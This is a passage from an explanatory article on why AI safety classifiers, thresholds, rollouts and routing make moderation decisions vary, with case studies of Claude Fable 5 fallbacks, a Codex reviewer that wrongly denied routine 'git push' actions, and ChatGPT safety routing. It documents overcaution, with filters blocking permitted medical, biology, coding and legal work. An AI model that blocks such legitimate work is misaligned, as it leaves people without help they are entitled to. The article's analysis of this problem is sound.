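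Most of the 5,000 extra blocked requests in the earlier example would probably come from chemists, security engineers and nurses, because borderline requests cluster around sensitive subjects.

### When the score itself varies

A question's score can vary from one try to the next, for instance because the model words its answer differently. If the scores follow a bell curve with average s and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is t, then

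P(block) = Φ((s − t) / σ).

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable. On another service, the digoxin question might average 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.50, that service would block the question 16% of the time. If the provider lowered the threshold to 0.45, the service would block it 50% of the time.

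| Threshold | Chance of a block | Chance that two tries differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.45 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.40 | 84% | 27% |
| 0.35 | 98% | 4% |

Decisions on the question are least predictable when the threshold equals the question's average score. If the provider keeps tightening the threshold, decisions become predictable again because the service nearly always blocks the question.

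### Flips in one direction

If scores stay the same, moving the threshold flips decisions in only one direction. Lowering it from 0.50 to 0.45 blocks requests that score between the two values and unblocks none. Raising it only unblocks requests. Retraining a classifier usually flips some decisions in each direction, so the direction of the flips is a clue to what the provider changed.

Noise makes this pattern less clear, but it can still be detected. Suppose someone sends 100 questions like the one in the table, once before the threshold drops from 0.50 to 0.45 and once after. On average, 42 questions go from answered to blocked (0.84 × 0.50) and 8 go from blocked to answered (0.16 × 0.50). If the threshold had stayed at 0.50, about 13 would have gone each way. Many more switches in one direction than the other are therefore evidence of a real change.

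Other changes can produce the same lopsided count. An extra filter can only add blocks, and a retrained classifier that scores everything slightly higher looks just like a lower threshold from outside. If a provider tightens its cybersecurity threshold and loosens its biology threshold on the same day, decisions flip both ways overall, and the pattern appears only after someone sorts the questions by subject. In a system like Constitutional Classifiers++, lowering either the escalation threshold or the final one can only add blocks, but lowering one and raising the other can flip decisions both ways.

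### Thresholds that customers set

The hospital may have moved the threshold itself. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, such as violence and self-harm. The model also returns flags, but developers can apply their own cutoffs to the scores. If the hospital's IT department lowers its self-harm cutoff on Monday evening, the nurse's question about a poisonous dose might be blocked on Tuesday without any change at OpenAI.

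A cutoff is easier to choose when the score has a clear meaning. OpenAI calibrated its moderation scores to reflect how likely the content is to match each category, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. About a fifth of the texts that score 0.20 for self-harm should then match that category, and the developer can weigh that probability against the harm of blocking a text wrongly and of missing a match.

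The right cutoff also depends on the traffic. Suppose matching content is ten times rarer in a hospital's staff chatbot than in the calibration data, and the two kinds of text otherwise look the same. The odds that a text scoring 0.20 matches then fall from 1:4 to about 1:40, a probability of 2.4%. The hospital would need a higher cutoff than a public chat service to strike the same balance.

A cutoff can also go out of date. OpenAI plans to upgrade the model continuously and warns that policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". If a hospital sets a cutoff of 0.30 in spring, a text that scored 0.28 then may score 0.33 in autumn and be blocked, even though the cutoff hasn't changed. Google avoids this problem by leaving the configurable filter unchanged for a released model version.

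The developer's code also affects what users see. If the moderation step fails, OpenAI may return an error instead of a score, and the developer has to decide whether to show the answer anyway. A reply that declines a harmful request can score high because it discusses the subject, so a strict cutoff on answers may replace the model's refusal with an error message. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than as automatic blocks. Some providers offer separate access to customers whose work needs looser limits than the general public gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such access for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

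## Retrained classifiers and rewritten rules

When a provider retrains a safety classifier, the service starts answering some requests it used to block, and usually also starts blocking some it used to answer. An update that makes the filter more accurate overall can therefore block a nurse's request that the service used to answer.

### Counting changed decisions

Churn is the share of requests on which an old and a new version of a classifier disagree. If f_old(x) and f_new(x) are their decisions on a request x, then

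C = P(f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)).

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests. The old version blocks 5,000 of them. The new version blocks 4,000, including 2,000 that the old one also blocked. The total falls by 1,000, but the new version blocks 2,000 requests that the old one answered and answers 3,000 that the old one blocked. The versions disagree on 5,000 requests, so churn is 0.5%.

The same totals of 5,000 and 4,000 fit very different updates:

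| Requests that both versions block | Newly answered | Newly blocked | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 0.9% |

Churn also follows from the error rates if there are only two possible labels, such as harmful and harmless. The versions then disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. The old version alone is wrong with probability e_old − P(both wrong), and the new version alone with probability e_new − P(both wrong). Adding these gives

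C = e_old + e_new − 2P(both wrong).

In the example, this is 0.5% + 0.4% − 2 × 0.2%, or 0.5% again.

Churn therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) states this limit as a lemma. A filter that wrongly blocks few requests must have low churn on harmless ones, but a low figure can mislead. Churn in the example is only 0.5%, yet half of the new version's 4,000 blocks are of requests the old version would have answered. For a filter that rarely blocks anything, the share of blocks that are new is more useful than churn.

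Calibration can hide churn completely. If both versions each flag 100 of the same 100,000 reference conversations but only 60 conversations appear in both sets, the flag rate stays at 0.1% while 80 decisions change.

### More accurate, with new mistakes

Researchers studied this problem in other kinds of software long before chatbots had safety filters. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the new version only corrects old mistakes, churn (the share of decisions that change) is 1%. If it corrects all the old mistakes and makes entirely new ones, churn is 19%, and of every 19 changed decisions, 10 are improvements and 9 are new errors.

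Cormier and colleagues worried mainly that churn makes it hard to tell whether an update helps. When every change is an improvement, a developer can confirm that the update helps by checking ten changed decisions. At 19% churn, the developer has to check almost 1,000. The filter in the earlier example lies between these extremes, since 60% of its changes are improvements. According to their table, a developer who checks 100 changes needs to find at least 59 improvements for a statistically significant result. With a true share of 60%, that would happen only about 62% of the time. A developer who checks 1,000 changes needs 527 improvements and is almost certain to find them.

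Measuring churn itself is much easier, because nobody has to judge which version is right. A provider can run both versions on a large number of unlabelled requests and count the disagreements.

Cormier and colleagues also trained pairs of classifiers on three public datasets, giving the second classifier in each pair more examples and a few more input features. On one dataset, a classifier's accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, with 1.7 improvements for every new mistake. So about 37% of the changed predictions were new mistakes, and the accuracy figures imply a churn of roughly 2%. Another type of classifier had an accuracy of 94.8% both before and after the update because its improvements and new mistakes almost cancelled out.

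Companies that sell automated scores have the same problem. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, by engineers at the fraud-detection company Sift, says that changing a model reduces stability "even when that change is an improvement". Most of Sift's customers use its scores in ways that are sensitive to shifts in their distribution. For example, a shop that holds back every order with a fraud score above 80 will hold back a different set of orders after an update.

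For the user, the direction of a change matters more than the amount of churn. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore focuses on "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. When the request is harmless, a negative flip means that the new version blocks a request the old one allowed. Some training methods reduce churn. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021), for example, trains the new version partly to imitate the old one.

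### Why similar classifiers disagree

Retraining a classifier on new data causes churn, but retraining it on the same data can too. Training starts from random parameter values and feeds in the examples in random groups. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) lists both among the causes of churn, along with hardware, and notes that the same procedure can produce models with "drastically different predictions on the same datapoints".

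*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports on five training runs of a network that recognises objects in photographs. Each run reached an accuracy of about 76%, but predictions for individual photographs varied widely between runs. If safety classifiers behave the same way, a provider could change some moderation decisions just by repeating the training.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured churn for small neural networks on three datasets about income, credit and mortgages. To simulate a large update, they trained the old version on half of the data and the new one on all of it. Churn was 4.2–5.8%. For a small update, in which the old version had 95% of the data, churn was 0.7–2.9%. A standard measure of how well the networks separated the two classes stayed at about 0.89 throughout (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), so someone who looked only at overall performance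 would have missed the changes.

For a safety classifier on a general chatbot, churn across all traffic should be far lower than these percentages, because nearly all requests are clearly harmless. Most of the churn should be among borderline requests. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* supports this with a proof that two versions are less likely to disagree about a case when both are confident about it.

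A rough calculation shows how strongly changed decisions could concentrate near the threshold. Suppose retraining shifts each score by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. If the threshold stays at 0.70, the digoxin question, which scored 0.69, has about a 37% chance of ending up above it. The chance is about 0.04% for a question that scored 0.60 and practically zero for the birthday poem, which scored 0.03.

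A provider can partly predict which decisions an update will change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained several equally good versions of the old model and noted the cases on which they disagreed. Those included 73–85% of the cases that changed in the small update and 47–68% of those that changed in the large one. So if several equally good versions of today's filter disagree about the digoxin question, the nurse has reason to expect a different decision after some future update.

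Networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty had higher churn, at 6.7–12% for the large update. Their uncertainty estimates did, however, help to identify the unstable cases.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 and its successor several times in 2026 and described the changes publicly. At the launch on June 9, Anthropic set up fallbacks to Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests, most biology and chemistry requests, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model.

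The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is hard to interpret because, as *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out, a session can be one question or a whole day's work by an AI agent. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of a fallback, the chance of at least one would be 1% in a session of 10 requests and 39% in a session of 500.

An early outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows how much the blocks varied by subject. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The test ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where a flagged question produced an error message instead of a weaker model's answer.

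| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection among giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the cause was almost certainly the filter on Fable 5. The test included each question only once, so it can't distinguish random variation from consistent blocking. The sample of 15 questions per subject was also small. If the true blocking rate were 82%, all 15 would still be blocked about one time in 20. The pattern does fit Anthropic's later statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

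The mix of tasks also changes the figure. Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested Fable 5 before the launch and saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, because the index is made up of demanding tasks and Anthropic counted sessions in ordinary use.

### The July classifier

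Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, when the US government placed export controls on it after a report from Amazon's researchers. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the model came back on July 1. It returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained during the suspension.

Anthropic reported that this classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but did not say how many more harmless coding requests it flagged. A programmer who used Fable 5 on June 11 and again on July 1 was therefore using the same model with a different filter. The nurse had less reason to notice, because the announced change concerned cybersecurity.

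Some users concluded that the model itself had become worse. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, software developer paddo (2026) recalls that people in July "swore it was dumber" until an outside benchmark showed that the model was unchanged and a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo calls this rerouting quiet, although Anthropic had announced that users would get a notice. People may have overlooked the notices in long agent sessions, but this can't be determined from the post.

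A provider can also change how many fallbacks people see without flagging more requests. Anthropic's decision in June to turn its hidden safeguard on AI-development requests into a visible fallback would have had this effect.

### The August rewrite

For the August 7 update, Anthropic first spent several weeks rewriting the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or harmful ends).

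In Anthropic's tests, an update to the launch filter cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. If the launch filter produced 1,000 fallbacks, the new one would produce about 150, so at least 850 of the original requests would now go through. If the new filter still catches the dual-use requests, those 850 were harmless by Anthropic's own standard, and at least 85% of the launch filter's biology fallbacks in the tests were false positives.

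Fallbacks on harmless requests could have fallen by more than 85%. If 100 of the original 1,000 fallbacks were on dual-use requests and stayed in place, fallbacks on harmless requests fell from 900 to 50, or by about 94%. Anthropic later described the 85% as the drop in how often the filter fires on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions can be exactly right only if the rate of decline was the same for this group as for all requests.

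The change probably helped most people who ask medical questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that some users had complained in the preceding months that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped halfway through a task. These complaints support Anthropic's account of the problem but don't show how common it was.

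The fallback model for flagged biology requests also changed, from Opus 4.8 at launch to Opus 5 by August. A toxicologist whose question triggered the filter at launch and again in August could have received a noticeably different answer each time, even though the moderation decision was the same.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

On September 1, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with another cybersecurity update. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of Claude Code about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. It attributed part of the reduction to a rule change that lets the model search for software vulnerabilities. Writing code that exploits a vulnerability still leads to a fallback, and so does penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

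The announcement also describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives. But under the rules in force in July, Anthropic meant the classifier to block requests to find vulnerabilities, so blocking them wasn't a mistake. The 60% drop therefore reflects both a classifier that recognises harmless work better and a rule that permits more, and users can't tell how much each contributed.

The formula based on error rates also fails when the rules change, because it assumes that each request has one correct label. The correct decision for a request to check a program for vulnerabilities was "fall back" in August and "answer" in September. Two classifiers that each followed their month's rules perfectly would both have error rates of zero, but churn on such requests would be 100%. The definition C = P(f_old(x) ≠ f_new(x)) still works because it doesn't depend on which decision is right.

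The new filter still flagged harmless work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored 55.8% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos scored 60.9%. paddo attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points to cybersecurity filters that intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The filters could well have intervened on more than 5.1% of tasks, because Opus 4.8 took over the flagged tasks and presumably solved some of them.

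Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, again with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic had recently expanded the two verification programmes through which organisations can get looser safeguards.

### What the averages leave open

Anthropic's figures on Fable can't be joined into one series, because each counts something different:

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
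| June 9 | under 5% | Sessions in which the safeguards triggered, in all subjects |
| July 1 | over 99% | Attempts at the reported bypass that the new classifier blocks |
| August 7 | about 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| September 1 | about 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

The comparisons also have different starting points: August's is with the launch filter, and September's is with a cybersecurity filter that had become stricter in July. Suppose the July classifier raised interventions from 100 to 150 for some fixed amount of coding. A 60% cut then brings them down to 60, which is 40% below the level at launch. If the July classifier had raised them to 250, the same cut would only have returned them to the June level of 100.

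None of these percentages shows how many requests were newly blocked. The 150 biology fallbacks that remain out of every 1,000 could all be on requests that the launch filter also flagged, or some could be on requests that it let through.

New blocks must be rare in school biology because the launch filter left so few questions unblocked. In medicine, 7 of the 15 college questions got through in the early outside test, so some could be newly blocked. The nurse's digoxin question is at risk because it involves both the interpretation of lab results, which Anthropic opened up in August, and toxicology, one of the subjects it kept behind the filter. A classifier with more detailed rules might treat the question as an ordinary lab result and let it through, or as toxicology and block it. After such a large loosening, an answer is more likely, but an 85% average can't rule out a new block.

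### A reworded instruction in Codex

If a safety check is a language model that follows written instructions, providers can change it by rewriting its instructions, without retraining anything. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits files and runs commands for a programmer, and it has a reviewer of this kind. The reviewer, which OpenAI calls Guardian or Auto-review, judges whether an action is safe before Codex carries it out. A denial works like a block, but it stops an action instead of an answer.

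On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program with a reworded instruction for the reviewer. According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a blog about Codex, the change led the reviewer to classify ordinary uploads of finished code changes to a private repository, made with the command "git push", as attempts to steal data. According to the post, the reviewer also misclassified routine publishing of software packages as an attack on other people's software, and scheduled replacement of passwords and keys as theft.

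OpenAI withdrew the new wording four days later, in version 0.144.2. According to the release note quoted in the blog, the company restored the previous review policy "after rolling back a prompting regression". This is good evidence that the rewording went wrong and that OpenAI reversed it. The quoted note doesn't mention which actions the reviewer had denied, so the blog is the only source for the examples. Neither source gives the number of affected users. The blog also lists at least ten complaints about false positives in Codex between April and July. The new wording can't have caused those made before July 9, and several of the listed complaints concern a separate classifier for cybersecurity risks.

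A wrong denial in an agent can have effects beyond one lost answer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex passes the reviewer's reasons to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent may continue only with a clearly safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten within a rolling window, Codex interrupts the agent's turn.

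This rule makes the agent sensitive to the reviewer's error rate. If the reviewer wrongly denies 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that it denies three given harmless actions in a row is one in a million. If a rewording raises the rate to 50% for the actions in a particular job, the chance rises to one in eight. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that has just failed to upload its work will often try something similar next. This makes an interruption even more likely.

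According to the blog, no set of tests can guarantee that a new instruction is better than the old one in every case. That is true, and it also applies to retrained classifiers. But uploading code is among the most common things programmers do. If the reviewer did deny it as often as the blog suggests, even a short trial on everyday actions should have exposed the problem before release.

OpenAI could fix the error in days because the old instruction was still available and acceptable. Restoring it also brought back the old decisions, apart from noise. A programmer who ran the same command on July 8, 10 and 14, updating Codex each time a new version came out, might have seen it allowed, denied and allowed again. Anthropic could not revert its filters for Fable 5. The model had no biology filter before the one it launched with, and going back to the June cybersecurity filter would have reopened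 the bypass that the July filter closed. Anthropic had to train new classifiers, and each could bring new blocks.

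## Experiments, staged rollouts and routing

Providers often give a new classifier, threshold or instruction to only some of their users at first. They also route requests, choosing which model or system handles each one. A nurse and a colleague at the next desk may therefore be using different versions of the same service.

### How an A/B test divides users

In an A/B test, a provider gives some users a new version of something, keeps the rest on the current one and compares the results. The software usually picks the groups with a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software might join the nurse's account identifier to the test's name, hash the result and keep the last two digits. If the test takes 10% of users, accounts with a number from 00 to 09 get the new version.

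Including the test's name makes each test draw a different 10% of accounts instead of putting the same accounts in every test.

If a provider runs five such tests at once, a user is in none of them with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. So about 41% of users are in at least one, and about 8% are in two or more. A difference between two users is even more likely. They have the same version in one test with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and in all five with probability 0.82⁵, or 37%. The other 63% of pairs differ in at least one test, though most of the differences would have nothing to do with moderation.

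Hashing the account keeps each person in the same group for as long as the test runs. A running test can therefore explain why the service blocks the nurse and answers the colleague, but not why the nurse got an answer on Monday and a block on Tuesday, unless the test started or stopped in between. When people aren't logged in, the software has to hash something else, such as a browser cookie, so a nurse who uses the ward computer one day and a phone the next could switch groups.

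### One change, several days

In a staged rollout, the same kind of number determines when a user gets a change. Suppose a provider gives a new classifier to 5% of users on Monday, 25% on Wednesday and everyone on Friday. Account 03 gets it on Monday, account 17 on Wednesday and account 60 on Friday. Suppose also that the old classifier blocks the digoxin question 2% of the time and the new one blocks it 90% of the time.

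| Stage | Average chance of a block | Pairs of users on different versions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | 2% | 0% |
| 5% of users | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 25% of users | 24% | 37.5% |
| All users | 90% | 0% |

The average rises over several days, but each user sees a single jump. On Thursday, nurses on an internet forum would disagree about whether the service answers the question, and all of them could be right. If the provider notices the problem that day and withdraws the classifier, only a quarter of users will have seen the change and its reversal.

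Providers often stage rollouts by subscription as well. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 started reaching paying users on October 7, 2026, and users of the Free and Go plans the following day. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a menu option called "Latest", which switches to the newest model once it reaches the user's account. Users who have explicitly chosen the older GPT-5.6 Sol stay on it. A user who leaves the menu on "Latest" can therefore get a different model overnight without changing any settings.

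A rollout can introduce new safety checks. When GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on September 3, it came with extra monitoring that can pause or stop a conversation if an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions.

Even an update with no safety purpose can affect the filters. In June 2025, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had withdrawn a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The version was intended to improve the length of responses, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. The note doesn't specify whether those flags blocked any answers. If they did, some users had more answers blocked until OpenAI withdrew the version.

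### Suspected and confirmed experiments

Users who notice a change often suspect an experiment, usually with little evidence. In *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, a ChatGPT subscriber reports that the model in every conversation set to GPT-5.6 had begun to identify itself as GPT-5.5 Thinking, on all devices. The subscriber concluded that this "looks like an account-level fallback or A/B test issue". The problem seems to have been tied to the account, but an ordinary fault could also cause that, and a model's description of itself is unreliable. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, another user thought OpenAI had been A/B testing different Codex models, but gave no evidence ruling out other kinds of routing.

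OpenAI has confirmed experiments with its models' thinking time. In January 2026 it lowered the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, for a third. It made another small cut on February 3 and corrected the mistake the next day. OpenAI attributed such adjustments to "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed. The experiments weren't about safety, but they could affect refusals, since OpenAI says that its reasoning models, which think at length before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently. That side effect is only a guess.

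The company has also confirmed a test of safety behaviour itself, in ChatGPT in September 2025.

### Safety routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. This isn't a fallback in the sense used here, because the reasoning model may be more capable than the chosen one.

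By the end of the month, users had noticed the switches and were complaining. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that it worked message by message and switched models only temporarily, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users could not turn the routing off at the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

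Turley's statement confirms the test but leaves out how OpenAI chose the users, so it may have been a general trial and not an A/B test. The exact trigger is also unclear. Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au, 2025) criticised this discrepancy and reported that prompts meant for GPT-5 had gone to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder also credits users with identifying that model.

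One subscriber's experience seems to contradict Turley. In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, the user describes chats that stayed on a restricted model whatever the topic, and says that OpenAI's support staff attributed this to a safety routing test. Both accounts could be true if the router processes the whole conversation before each message, because an early emotional remark would stay in the input and could lead to the same decision every time.

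On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed which model received conversations that its router had flagged for signs of distress. It wrote that the faster GPT-5 Instant now handled these signs as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The router therefore began sending these conversations to Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning. Someone who sent similar messages a week before and a week after the change could have received answers from two different models, even though the router had flagged both.

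On September 14, 2026, OpenAI stopped Instant from switching to a reasoning model for hard questions on the Plus and Pro plans, but noted that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". An unexpected switch on those plans now has fewer possible causes, though usage limits remain one besides safety routing. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves to GPT-5.6 Thinking, so someone who asks many questions early in the week may get a different model's refusals by Friday.

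### Messages, conversations and accounts

How long a flag affects the user depends on whether the provider's response applies to a message, a conversation or an account. ChatGPT's safety routing is supposed to apply to single messages. In Anthropic's apps, a fallback leaves the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back in the menu. Even then, the flagged request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks for developers can restrict a whole account, and OpenAI refers to a seven-day period after which access returns unless support restores it sooner.

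The same false positive rate can therefore do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one message in 1,000, and a user sends 50 messages a day in a single conversation. If a flag affects only its own message, 0.1% of messages are affected. If it also affects the rest of that day's conversation, the share rises to about 2.5%. If every flag restricted the account for seven days, the user would average 20 normal days between restrictions and be restricted about 26% of the time. OpenAI restricts accounts only when suspicious traffic passes a threshold, so the real share should be much lower.

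Moderation decisions also depend on contracts and user settings. For customers with zero data retention, an arrangement that limits what OpenAI stores, the company adds checks that can stop individual requests. Two security firms using the same model can therefore get different decisions because their data contracts differ. In Anthropic's apps, a flag pauses the conversation for users who have turned off automatic model switching, while other users get an answer from a weaker model.

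### The rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex users

In February 2026, OpenAI rerouted some Codex users from GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, to the older GPT-5.2. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the company's first launch under the precautions for "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), also published on February 5, warned that automated monitors might affect developers and security professionals "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers".

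A week later, a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning noticed that it was suddenly much slower and felt different. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber describes turning on Codex's logs and finding "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a completed response.

The log is strong evidence that GPT-5.2 wrote that response. The slowness alone would have been weak evidence, because a user in the forum discussion found GPT-5.3-Codex itself about three times slower than its predecessor.

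The log doesn't show the reason for the switch, but *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes a statement that attributes the rerouting to the cybersecurity checks. The statement's wording suggests that it came from OpenAI. It says that users can verify their identity to regain the model and that Codex will notify those affected, which implies that Codex wasn't yet notifying everyone.

The subscriber with the log had verified, but reported the next day that the rerouting was back. The approval may not have taken effect yet, or the second switch may have had another cause, such as a fault. OpenAI's launch announcement didn't estimate how many developers the monitors would affect. The complaints show that the rerouting happened, but not whether it affected 0.1% of users or 10%.

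Because the restriction applied to accounts, two developers could submit the same harmless change at the same time and have it handled by different models. Rewording the request might not have helped, because the cause could have been something in the developer's earlier traffic.

### Access for verified professionals

Providers use identity verification as part of a wider system that gives approved professionals looser limits. OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" can come from someone who wants to fix a program or someone who wants to attack it. Knowing who is asking helps to tell the two apart.

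The programme now includes the access levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Red requires separate approval. According to OpenAI, approval for Blue covers only a specific combination of person or service, workspace or developer project, model and product. A security engineer with approval in one product could therefore have the same request stopped in another. Some model names are aliases that OpenAI's software translates into a specific model, and the result can depend on the customer's approval, so even the name may not identify the system.

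Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity covers Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5. A verified security firm that moves to the newer model may therefore start getting fallbacks on work that Opus 5 would have done.

These programmes should make decisions more predictable for people whose work is often borderline, but they would do little for the nurse. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations that do research and development, and a hospital ward may not qualify. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, but its September 2026 update added sources of medical information, with no mention of looser filters.

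### The same words with different input

The service also reads material such as saved memory and attached files, which can change while the nurse's words stay the same. The conversation may contain different earlier messages, or the hospital may have edited its system instructions (standing directions that a developer gives the model). If the chatbot searches the web, it might find a pharmacology textbook on Monday and a news story about a poisoning on Tuesday.

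Some of this input changes by itself. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT better information about the user's local time. The time alone is unlikely to change moderation decisions often, but Desyatirikov's test with the 40-digit numbers showed that refusals can depend on details just as trivial.

ChatGPT can also take into account warning signs from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about these signs. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns, currently self-harm and harm to others. If the nurse had spoken of suicide one evening, the model might withhold toxic digoxin levels the next morning, even if the question was worded the same as on any other day, and that caution would be reasonable.

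The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also compared ordinary replies with and without the notes and found no meaningful difference in what users preferred. That is reassuring about everyday quality, but the comparison could easily miss a rare refusal caused by a mistaken note.

A user can remove some of the hidden input by using ChatGPT's temporary chats, which by default leave out memory, custom instructions and plugins. Two temporary chats are therefore a fairer comparison than two normal ones, but the time and the search results can still differ, and OpenAI's description of temporary chats doesn't mention safety summaries.

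### Filters that other companies add

Many people use a model through another company's product, which may have its own filter. Zapier, for example, connects programs so that they can pass work to each other automatically. In September 2025, gwinig (2025) reported in *AI by Zapier Content Moderation Error Issue* that, since the previous day, the product had rejected every prompt in a set of automations for personal injury law. The prompts described car accidents and similar cases, with "nothing graphic". The error message cited a content moderation policy.

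The same prompt worked when gwinig sent it through a separate step that used Google's AI Studio. Inside AI by Zapier, prompts failed with both ChatGPT and Gemini models. Two rival companies are unlikely to start rejecting the same legal prompts on the same day, so a change in Zapier's own filter or settings is more likely. This is one user's report, and the only reply came from another forum member, who suggested contacting support.

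Replit is a service whose AI agent builds software. In *Why has this started happening today?*, a Replit user passes on support staff's explanation that a stricter content policy was affecting Power mode but not Economy mode. A block could also carry over to later requests in the same session, even after the user had reworded the original one. The user had worked the same way for three months without trouble. If support's explanation was right, a setting that appears to concern performance and cost was also changing moderation decisions. The report is second-hand, however, and doesn't explain when or why the policies had diverged.

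Intermediaries also reroute requests for reasons unrelated to content. On July 20, 2026, GitHub (2026) reported that a supplier was returning errors for GPT-5.3-Codex in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, and that GitHub was automatically rerouting traffic. If some of those requests went to a different model, the fault could have temporarily changed which of a programmer's requests were refused.

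## How a provider can measure drift

Unlike the nurse, a provider can find out which of these causes led to Tuesday's block, because it can send the same requests through its own service every day and look up which model, classifiers and thresholds handled them. Some decisions will differ from day to day by chance, so the provider has to test whether more differ than chance would explain.

### The fixed test set

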